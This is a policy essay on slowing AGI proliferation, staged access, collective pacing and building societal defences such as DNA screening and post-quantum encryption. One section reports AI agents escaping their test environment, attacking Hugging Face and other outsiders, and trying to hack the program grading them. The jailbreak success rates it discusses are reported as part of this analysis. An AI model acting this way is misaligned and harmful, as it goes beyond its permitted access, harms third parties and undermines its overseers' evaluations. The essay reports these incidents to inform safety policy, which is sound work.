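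Physics fixes how much uranium a bomb needs, but better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. The 95 per cent correlation shows that more compute goes with more capability, but it does not establish a minimum that will still apply in five years.

Hendrycks and colleagues concede, I think correctly, that securing weights against the most capable states is implausible, and this further weakens the plan. Such security could take years of extreme effort and drive away many of the researchers American companies depend on, since Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most of these companies. They therefore aim to protect weights only from well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders. But if great powers can steal from one another, a dangerous model will soon exist in several countries, and the chance that terrorists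 get it will depend on whoever guards it worst. The plan then can't work unless rivals cooperate. The nuclear precedent gives us good reason to think that chip controls can slow the spread of AGI, but not that they will hold for eighty years.

### What safety-first development requires

If controls mainly delay proliferation, much depends on how the leading developers use that time. Safety-first development involves different requirements for them before training, before internal use and before release.

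Precautions have to start during training. AI systems now learn partly by acting as agents, carrying out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line, so a model can do damage before its training is finished. The developer therefore has to isolate the training environment, secure the weights and decide in advance which capabilities will require stronger safeguards.

Employees may use a new model internally to work on the company's own code, including the code for its successor, before anyone outside knows the model exists. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed a law on this in November 2026. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would have to assess a frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and when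 they release it. He also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build the next one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety work.

Outsiders should test the model before its release. The Decoder reported that in June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory tests by qualified third parties for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A government agency could block a model that failed, much as regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. The American government already had some of this power. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. It also reports that OpenAI could at first offer GPT-5.6 only in restricted tiers because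 officials had found similar capabilities in it.

These steps matter most at the frontier because dangerous capabilities appear there first. The leading developer can find one in a model before releasing it, warn people and hold the model back. A developer six months behind will probably hear of the capability from the leader. If the leader does not test for it or does not disclose it, everyone else may first learn of the capability from an attack.

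### GPT-6 Astra and staged access

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows how this can work. On 7 August 2026, based on test results only days old, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had "critical" cyber capabilities. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the finding and defined the threshold. A model reaches it if, without human guidance, it can either find unknown security flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

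OpenAI had meanwhile delayed parts of Astra's development. It paused some frontier training for two weeks, kept one large training run on hold until 28 August, and strengthened its monitoring. When it released Astra on 3 September, it reserved the advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. It planned to give other defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

Under staged access, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and opens the riskier functions to one group after another, starting with the people it trusts most. The purpose is to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* describes an earlier version of OpenAI's scheme, in which individuals verified their identity online, companies applied for whole teams, and researchers who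 needed the most permissive tools could apply for an invitation-only tier. By April, OpenAI was extending the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

The public learned of Astra's abilities less than four weeks before its release, but the defenders' advantage can last longer than that, until attackers get past the safeguards, steal the weights or obtain a comparable model elsewhere. Attackers could plausibly get past the safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker's attempts were independent and each had the remaining 8.5 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would have a 59 per cent chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has further layers behind the refusals,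 including classifiers and closer monitoring of risky accounts. Someone who has to try ten times is also easier to catch. But harmful requests do sometimes get past the safeguards on hosted systems. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill*, citing the Washington Post, reports that militants in Yemen used Claude's coding tools while working on guidance software for rockets. Claude blocked many of their requests, but some got through. The militants did not succeed in developing the weapons.

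Two features of the Astra release may not carry over to AGI. Requests for help with hacking are fairly easy to recognise, so OpenAI could restrict that kind of work and sell the rest. An AGI would be valuable for its general ability to do research, and a developer could not easily withhold the dangerous part of that ability. OpenAI also judged for itself, by its own rules, that its safeguards were good enough for release.

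### Does racing to stay ahead make the leader careless?

A developer can slow down without being overtaken only if it has a lead, and it gets a lead by moving fast. Critics say that the effort to stay ahead will produce unsafe AGI, and some people at the leading developers partly agree. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

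In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends Anthropic's position with what he calls a race to the top, in which a company that does well while behaving responsibly puts pressure on the others to match it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices decided them, and he finds that those companies soon take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best when Anthropic is in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that competitors copy the leader's speed as well as its safety practices, which is a bad trade if those practices are still inadequate. He also notes Amodei's concession that a company in second place can set an example too, though a less powerful one.

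The usual answer is that a careful developer who drops out leaves the lead to a careless one. Anthropic makes the same argument about countries, saying that democracies must lead because the leaders will shape the rules. This answer holds only if the developer who stays is more careful than the one who would replace it, and gives up some of its lead when safety requires it. There is some evidence for the second condition. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve its security and alignment, and Amodei said that no incident had forced the delay.

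Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the public should rely on such choices. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed to slow it, and Karpf asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Amodei agrees that self-regulation is not enough and wants binding rules. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company quoted by Freedom Bunker, objects that officials who can switch off AI systems may abuse that power, and that rules covering only the largest developers would let those developers write them and shut out newcomers. Both objections challenge the word "accountable" in the original claim, because the candidates so far for holding the few developers to account are the developers themselves and governments that have their own uses for AGI.

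### When careful developers' agents attacked outsiders

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could turn security flaws into working attacks. The agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. They also tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. According to OpenAI's own report, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

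Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that the company had set up wrongly, Anadolu Agency reported on 31 July. According to Digital Trends, the UK's AI Security Institute has since documented further unauthorised actions online by models from both companies.

The companies had given a task to agents with strong hacking skills without properly sealing off the environment they worked in. No person acted maliciously. No outsider had stolen the models, and neither company meant them to attack these targets. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that it had guarded its customers' use of the models better than its own. The behaviour was also repeatable. When OpenAI recreated the test conditions with decoy targets, GPT-5.6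 Sol, running without those safeguards, tried to break into them in 56 per cent of the tests.

The incidents are therefore good evidence that a developer with money, expertise and a declared commitment to safety can still build something unsafe. Nonproliferation would not have helped, because the agents belonged to two of the few developers whom the policy would trust. The incidents are weaker evidence about malicious AGI, although agents that can do this by accident could presumably do it on instruction. Both companies did make their failures public, and OpenAI stopped some of its training while it repaired its defences, whereas a reckless developer might have done neither. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm with greater abilities could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gives no calculation, but he did treat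 the attack as a warning to every frontier company, including his own.

### Proposals to slow down together

More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. They observed that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

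The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, assessed the three claims behind the letter. It found empirical support, with much uncertainty, for the claim that companies are close to automating AI research. In one open-ended project on an AI safety problem, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 per cent, against 23 per cent for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. The other two claims, that such automation would be dangerous and that pacing is a good response, rest on qualitative arguments that the institute could not rule out. It recommends "if-then" pacing, in which experts would specify in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and compute to safety research, society's defences or wider use of existing AI. The institute also says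 that no measure should systematically disadvantage the more cautious companies and countries.

Amodei went further in September and argued that the slowdown should begin now. He had thought a pause pointless in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers. Current models can, and he believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

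1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators the kind of access that its employees have, so that outsiders can verify what it promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments would have to help, since some agreements of this kind are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

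Part of his case is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. The Institute for Progress notes that Anthropic's own benchmarks show a new, steeper trend, but independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. The case for pacing does not depend entirely on whether progress has sped up, because the agent incidents happened at the present speed.

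Anthropic took the first step on its own and OpenAI promised to match it, although thezvi reports that evaluators have not received the full access promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. These reactions cast doubt on the hope that rivals will readily see a shared interest in nonproliferation. The plan partly invites the Chinese criticism, since Amodei would combine cooperation on safety with export controls that keep China behind. The Toda Peace Institute thinks a coalition of democracies is too narrow to govern risks on this scale, and would let a body with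 wider legitimacy certify and restrict the most dangerous systems. The American and Chinese governments have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a much smaller step than limiting the speed of AI development.

### What a laggard gains if only the leader slows

Until there is an agreement, a leader that slows down does so alone. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If the leader pauses while its nearest rival continues, its lead shrinks by the length of the pause. Anthropic's six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead. A complete stop of 90 days would use up all of it, and between a quarter and a half of a six-to-twelve-month lead over China. The waiting period that Amodei proposes would use up less of the lead, because it restricts only what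 a new model may be used for, but it would apply again with every much more capable model.

If one developer holds back, its rival gains customers and perhaps staff. If AI systems speed up AI research, the rival may also gain a growing advantage from being the first to use a more capable one. It also sees the next dangerous capability first, which defeats the purpose of holding back if the rival is less careful. Freedom Bunker emphasises that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was holding back. This shows that Google did not join in, but not that it gained from the delay, since those models were probably in preparation before Anthropic announced it.

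The sum also overstates the loss if rivals learn from the leader. Suppose half of a rival's progress comes from copying the leader's methods. When the leader stops, the rival soon has less to copy, so six weeks of restraint may shorten the lead by only about three weeks. Amodei's admission that being in front speeds up the whole field supports this.

If all developers slow down together, the leader keeps its position. When everyone works at half speed, a rival that is behind by a fixed amount of progress needs twice as long to catch up, and L, the time before a new capability reaches others, also doubles. But an agreement slows only those who join it, so a slowdown confined to American companies would still shrink their lead over China.

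Even if the leader in AGI development spent its whole lead on safety, it would have only months. That would be enough time to test a model, repair its safeguards and let selected defenders use it first, but not to replace the old software in hospitals and power stations or build factories to make protective equipment and vaccines for a whole population.

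## The case for building defences before AGI spreads

People who expect AGI to spread whatever governments do see every restriction on it as a delay, and care most about how society uses the time. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) argues that export controls and ethical pledges may slow competitors, but cannot keep up with a technology that is cheap to copy and easy to repurpose. If so, a few months of restraint by a careful developer help only if somebody uses them to make power grids, hospitals and people harder to harm.

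Restrictions weaken because training costs fall. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which took at least $4.6 million of compute to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. At that rate, the price would have fallen below $5,000 by 2026. This extrapolates one company's claim over six years, so the exact figure is unreliable, but costs are clearly falling. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3.

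### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues describe five steps by which an AI system leads to damage. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Most AI policy, such as staged release, acts on development and spread, while adaptation acts on the three later steps. Climate policy is similarly divided between cutting emissions and coping with a warmer world, and the OECD estimates that 27 per cent of climate finance goes to coping.

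Adaptation can break the chain in three places. Avoidance makes dangerous use harder or less attractive. Defence makes dangerous use less likely to cause the initial harm, and remedy limits the damage that follows.

A terrorist group might tell an AGI to shut down a region's electricity. State hackers have already cut off power in Ukrainian cities without AI, but AI could make such attacks possible for small groups that fear retaliation less than states do.

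For avoidance, governments could begin by agreeing to trace and prosecute such groups across borders. The threat of prison will not deter people who want to die, so the grid's operators also need to deny them access, for example by detecting intruders while they are still exploring the network. For defence, the operators could use AI of their own to find and repair flaws in their software, and warn one another by sharing reports of attacks. If an attack succeeds anyway, the remedy is backup power for hospitals, engineers who have practised restarting the grid, and a scheme to compensate people for their losses.

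Several mediocre layers can together provide good protection. If avoidance prevented half of all attempts, defence stopped 90 per cent of the rest, and remedy averted 80 per cent of the damage from those that succeeded, only 1 per cent of the damage would remain (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2). These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, which a capable attacker would try to prevent. Remedies can be prepared without knowing how the attacker will get in. Hospitals, for example, need backup power whatever caused the blackout. Remedy is much less useful against a pandemic, because it cannot bring back people who have died.

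New threats will keep appearing, so Bernardi and colleagues want society to repeat a cycle with three steps:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks.
2. Find possible responses and compare them.
3. Put the best ones into practice and measure whether they work.

They call a society's capacity to do this its resilience. The first step depends on early information. Registers of large training runs can indicate where a new capability is likely to appear, tests before release can confirm it, and reports of misuse reveal what the tests missed. The cycle has worked at least once on a small scale, when two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, expected AI to become good at finding software flaws and funded work to harden infrastructure before it did.

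Societies tend to fail at the third step. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and the link between an AI system and the harm it does is usually harder to trace than the link between cigarettes and cancer. Bernardi and colleagues offer their examples to aid thinking and do not claim that any particular measure would work. Planners can use their framework to notice a missing layer, but not to judge whether the layers together would be enough.

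### Toner's adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, responded directly to Hendrycks and colleagues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She accepts most of their premises about terrorism but denies that strict nonproliferation is the only way to manage the danger.

Toner's objection depends on what a policy is trying to control. A government can track how close anyone is to AGI by watching a few enormous computing clusters, because the best model of the day is always expensive to train. Stopping novices from making smallpox is harder, because it means keeping a fixed level of ability out of their hands while the cost of reaching that level keeps falling. Toner compares this to a nuclear bomb that needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up suspecting anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary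 soil contains a little uranium. She writes that an AI task that needed a world-class cluster can often be done on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

Toner proposes treating the interval before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly forecast what bad actors will soon be able to do, and ends when those actors can do it. Its length is L + w, the lag plus any advance warning. She supports both limited restrictions to lengthen the lag and better forecasting to lengthen the warning. She praises AI companies for running uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. In 2025, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens.

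Toner proposes that governments use the buffer to teach operators of critical infrastructure about likely attacks and help them rework their security. She also wants incentives for defensive software that uses the best models available, and plans for recovering from an attack that affects the whole economy. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing broad vaccines and antivirals, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. She says she is an expert in neither field and her lists are only a sketch. The work would fall to local governments and start-ups as well as national agencies, and all of it could begin without a treaty.

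Her disagreement with nonproliferation is narrower than her title suggests. She is content for companies to keep new models private for months or years, and she thinks export controls can limit how many players build the largest clusters. She has also found that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay the spread of new capabilities by only a year or two. They still disagree about whether to plan for the restrictions failing. If the restrictions are certain to fail, a government that spends its whole budget enforcing them will have no defences ready when they do.

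### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, arrived at a similar programme because he distrusts concentrated power. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) restates his idea of "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which he first published about a year earlier. He wants inventors and funders to speed up technology, but to favour inventions that protect people over ones that help to attack them, and to avoid those that give a central authority more power. He thinks these aims support each other, because free and decentralised societies do best where defence is easy, and where attack is easy people eventually submit to whoever can protect them.

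He illustrates this with a story set in 2042. Wastewater tests and social media analysis have caught the last two potential pandemics early. When another virus appears, people download an update that lets their pocket air testers detect it, and any modern medical facility can soon make a vaccine from published instructions. Filters already clean the air in most buildings. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, which is enough to make the outbreak shrink. No authority has to give orders, and the protection works whether or not the people in charge are good.

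Some investors have acted on the idea. 80,000 Hours reports that Entrepreneur First, which helps found technology start-ups, created a programme for businesses building defensive technology.

The criticism that Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers. They told him that building all these defences would be fine if strong AI were fifty years away, but AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, so somebody also has to slow down the dangerous work. One of the two measures he proposes in response is legal liability for AI's users, for the companies that offer or develop it, and for the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to do catastrophic harm. This would give a water company a strong reason to secure its pumps. However, a small utility may be unable to afford either the security or the damages, so it would need help.

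If liability is not enough, Buterin would support a "soft pause", the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a renewal every week. The signatures would cover every chip or none, so nobody could switch off only a rival's. Consumer hardware would be exempt. He thinks people working in "wartime mode" could achieve as much in a year as they would in a century of working complacently.

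Bernardi and colleagues mainly offer planners a framework, whereas Toner asks for large public projects and Buterin for tools that ordinary people can use without trusting the state. DNA screening fits Toner's programme better than Buterin's, because somebody has to decide which sequences are dangerous and who may order them. Yet the soft pause that Buterin accepts is a more drastic restriction than anything Toner proposes. He accepts it because no government could use it alone, but three international bodies that can restrict most of the world's AI hardware are still a central authority of the kind he distrusts.

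### When the work has to begin

If defenders learn of a capability on the day it first appears at the frontier, their preparation window (the time before others can get it without safeguards) equals L, the lag between the frontier and other developers. Recent estimates suggest this lag is about four to seven months. Work on a defence that takes D months to build has to start at least D − L months before the capability appears.

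| Time needed to build the defence | Latest start, if the window is 4 months | Latest start, if the window is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 months before the capability appears | 1 month after |
| 24 months | 20 months before | 17 months before |
| 10 years | 9 years 8 months before | 9 years 5 months before |

Defenders who can finish in six months may be able to wait until they see the capability, if the window turns out to be long. A defence that takes two years to build has to start 17 to 20 months before the capability appears, so somebody must fund it based on a forecast about models nobody has trained yet. A ten-year defence against a capability expected in 2028 should have started in 2018 or early 2019.

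The table also shows that if work on a two-year defence starts on the day the capability appears, society will be exposed for 17 to 20 months. Some protection may arrive before the work is finished. If protection grows steadily, a two-year defence will be 17 to 29 per cent complete when the capability spreads, and a ten-year defence 3 to 6 per cent. Planners can improve on this by protecting the most important systems first.

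Delaying a capability's spread helps defences that are quick to build much more than slow ones. Suppose the soft pause prevented that spread for its whole length. This is a generous assumption, because the pause would not affect models that people had already downloaded. A one-year pause would reduce the head start needed for a two-year defence from 17–20 months to 5–8 months, and a two-year pause would remove the need for a head start. Even with a two-year pause, a ten-year defence would still have to start more than seven years early. Restrictions on AI can therefore allow enough time to build defences that take a year or two, but slower defences depend almost entirely on foresight or on finding a faster way to build them.

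### What to prepare

Nobody has built most of these defences on the scale that AGI might require. The lead times below are rough guesses for a rich country that has already decided to pay for the defences. The last column uses the same four-to-seven-month window.

| Preparation | Rough time to build | Head start needed |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing a known software flaw at most well-run organisations | 1–3 months | None |
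| Plans and drills for responding to a major attack | 6–12 months | Up to 8 months |
| Enforceable screening of DNA orders | 1–2 years | 5–20 months |
| Stockpiles of protective equipment | 1–2 years | 5–20 months |
| A national network for detecting new diseases | 2–3 years | 17–32 months |
| Backup power and water, with spare parts | 3–5 years | 2½–4½ years |
| Replacing encryption or old control equipment | About 10 years | About 9½ years |

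Operators can repair software quickly by installing an update, but repairs are very slow when the equipment cannot accept one. Defenders got some help in 2026, when OpenAI gave a selected group of them early access to its hacking tools, but they also had more to do. *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, calls 2026 "a year of unprecedented cyberattacks, outages and patching". Finding flaws faster will not help a hospital that has nobody to install the repairs.

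DNA screening means that a company checks both the sequence and the customer before it makes DNA to order. Many large suppliers already do this voluntarily, but an attacker needs only one seller that doesn't, so the difficulty is getting the rest to screen too. Toner's model for a rule came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025. He ordered a new screening framework that May.

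Disease detection can build on the waste-water testing that many countries began during the Covid pandemic. It needs laboratories and trained staff every year, even when they find nothing. Masks and respirators are simpler to buy, but they expire and need replacing. In January 2025 Buterin reported progress on open-source vaccines and growing interest in clean indoor air, although cleaning the air in most buildings would take far longer than stockpiling masks.

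Manufacturers often need more than two years to deliver a large transformer for a power grid, so a country that waits for an attack before ordering spares could leave some regions with unreliable power for a long time. Hospitals generally have generators, but those run only as long as the fuel lasts.

Incident response is among the cheapest preparations, and the American government made some progress on it in 2026. It agreed on the hotline with China. In December it also said that it was working more closely with AI developers, cloud providers, chip companies and infrastructure operators, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. As well as a contact list, people need practice working without the systems that an attack would disable.

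### The slow replacement of encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Most methods that protect the internet rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time but a large quantum computer could. No such computer is known to exist. The American standards institute NIST began choosing replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Trump sets US agencies a deadline for post-quantum migration*.

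Choosing the algorithms was only the first part of the work. In September 2022 the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2022) told the operators of military and intelligence systems which new methods they would have to adopt, with a target of finishing by 2035. Civilian agencies got firm dates much later, from an executive order (Federal Register, 2026) that requires them to protect key exchange on their most important systems by the end of 2030 and digital signatures by the end of 2031. The accompanying guidance, which MeriTalk's *OMB Issues Marching Orders to Agencies for PQC Migration* summarises, has agencies make inventories in 2026 and 2027 and complete the remaining systems by 2035, nine and a half years after the order. The order sets no deadline for critical infrastructure operators that are not government contractors, as Mondaq's *The Next Frontier Of Quantum Innovation* (2026) points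 out.

Hardware accounts for much of the delay. Devices have built-in checks that their software is genuine, and owners often cannot update these checks after purchase. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports the NSA's warning that buyers who choose equipment without the new protections may have to replace it at great expense. Organisations must also find out where they use encryption before they can change it, and many have been slow to act. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* cites a report that only 27 per cent of companies were set to deploy the necessary protections in good time.

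Discoveries at AI companies then shortened the schedule. On 2 December 2026 the NSA (2026) told operators to accelerate the change immediately. It cited a "significant threat" from progress in quantum computing and from discoveries affecting encryption now in use, which frontier AI companies had disclosed privately. Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government and withheld their methods. They also moved the replacement of their own encryption up from several years away to the first half of 2027.

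The severity of the weaknesses is not public. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. Steve Povolny, a security researcher quoted by ITPro, thinks this statement addresses a different question from the NSA's own warning, which it seems to contradict. Well-implemented encryption still works today, but spies are already collecting encrypted messages to read later.

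That kind of theft means defenders have to start earlier. If a record has to stay secret for S months, the new encryption must be in place S months before attackers can break the old one, so the head start becomes D + S − L. If replacing the encryption takes ten years and the records must stay secret for ten years, work has to begin about nineteen and a half years before the capability appears.

If other developers' models could repeat the discoveries four to seven months after the December warning, they would do so between April and July 2027, about when OpenAI and Anthropic would be finishing their own replacement. The first deadline for the most important federal systems would still be about three and a half years away, and the deadline for the last ones more than eight. This scenario is pessimistic, because a specific mathematical discovery may not spread as fast as general ability, and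 a weakness is not yet a practical attack. It still suggests that how long defences take to build depends partly on determination. Two rich companies could save several years once they were alarmed, although a power company with 1990s equipment would find that much harder.

Defenders had a head start only because they had spent ten years preparing for a different threat, a quantum computer able to break existing cryptography, which may not exist for another decade. The replacement standards use different mathematics and, according to OpenAI and Anthropic, do not share the weaknesses that AI has now found. Few people expected such an AI discovery in 2016, when the work began.

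The new standards may not be safe for ever either. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of them. MeriTalk reports that experts thought it fell far short of breaking either standard as used today. Otto (2026) concludes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the real measure of readiness is now agility, meaning the ability to exchange one algorithm for another instead of relying on any single one. An organisation that builds this ability now may need far less time for the next replacement, which would reduce D for every later threat to encryption.

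### Guesswork, complacency and superhuman attackers

Many defences can be prepared without knowing the details of an attack. Filters would remove airborne viruses that nobody has yet designed, and backup power helps after a storm as well as after a cyberattack. Sceptics object that defences against attacks nobody has seen are guesswork, and there is a real risk of preparing for the wrong one. A government might spend billions on masks and then face an attack on the banks. This risk is greatest for slow defences, which have to begin when least is known.

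A defence can also be worth building even if it turns out not to be needed. One that costs $10 billion and would prevent $200 billion of damage pays for itself on average if the chance of needing it is above 5 per cent. Waiting for better evidence is risky too, because people may discover that an open-weight model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone has misused it, as Özcan and colleagues warn. The objection is strongest against expensive defences that work against only one imagined attack, and I think planners should put off most of those until tests on real models support them.

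Preparation may also breed complacency. A developer could cite new stockpiles and emergency plans as a reason to release a dangerous model, and politicians might relax controls because the country looked ready. Toner writes that readers who conclude they can relax have misunderstood her, but her warning will not change a developer's commercial incentives. It would help to judge readiness by the defences that operators have installed and tested, not by plans or spending, and to delay the release of a dangerous capability until those defences are in place. The history of encryption suggests that complacency can arise without much preparation, since most companies were behind schedule after years of warnings, even though they had very little protection in place.

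The most serious objection is that defences may fail against an adversary more capable than any human. Physical defences have some advantage here, because nobody can hack a filter or a printed instruction. But such an adversary could still find an unprotected route, deceive the people who run the defences, or start several emergencies at once. Preparation is therefore likely to help most against a malicious person whose AGI is about as capable as skilled people, and much less against a superintelligence.

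Toner accepts this limit. She offers adaptation as an answer to misuse, which societies have long dealt with, and is much less hopeful that it would work against machines that escape human control. Even for misuse, she writes that if several new threats arrived within a few years, amid economic and political turmoil, "I don't particularly like our chances". Buterin would keep the soft pause in reserve for such a situation, but that also takes time to prepare, because it works only if manufacturers have already built the controls into most of the world's AI chips.

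## The case for open models and ordinary safeguards

Toner and Buterin want society to prepare for a danger they expect. Other writers think the danger is smaller or more familiar than advocates of preparation suggest, or that restricting AI would do more harm than letting it spread. Some expect existing institutions to have time to cope. Others argue that open-weight models are themselves a protection, and a few accept that people will misuse AI but see no good reason to plan for extinction.

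### Capability without power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for ordinary safeguards in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. In their usage, a "normal" technology can still be important. Narayanan compared AI to electricity in an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*. He expects AI's effects to take decades, because businesses have to solve many other problems before a more capable model is of much use to them.

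Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, meaning what a system can do, from power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. They accept that capabilities may increase indefinitely. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone could keep a sufficiently capable AI from gaining power, so they focus on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit its power, using methods that engineers already apply to other hazardous systems. With these methods, a program can access only the files and tools its task requires, stops automatically when it crosses a set limit, and acts in ways that people can reverse.

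Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to do much of this out of self-interest. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo was the most cautious and now leads, whereas Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind. This is encouraging, but people can easily trace a crash to the car that caused it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media companies had less reason to be careful, because researchers still dispute how much harm the companies' algorithms do.

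Limiting an AI's power helps most against unsafe AGI, because someone who wants to cause harm will give a malicious AGI as much power as they can. For misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put the main defences where the harm would occur. In their example, a criminal uses AI to collect personal details from social media and write a convincing email that tricks an employee into giving up a password. None of these tasks is harmful in itself, and the model that writes the email cannot distinguish fraud from marketing. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work whether a person or an AI wrote the message. The corresponding defence against biological weapons is to control who can buy the materials.

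*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. A more specific objection is that slow adoption protects people only from uses of AI that depend on it. A hospital may need years to introduce a new system, but a criminal can use one without institutional approval. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about misuse therefore depends on whether the defences at the point of harm are good enough.

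### Why nonproliferation might make the world more fragile

Toner thinks restrictions will eventually fail because training costs are falling. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions also make the eventual failure worse. While restrictions last, a few models serve most of the economy, so a flaw in one of them affects every product built on it. Computer worms did so much damage in the 2000s partly because so many machines ran Windows. Only researchers at a few companies can examine the models closely enough to find such flaws. Governments that rely on restrictions also have less reason to strengthen the power grid or screen DNA orders, which leaves society with few defences when somebody leaks the weights or finds a cheaper way to train a model.

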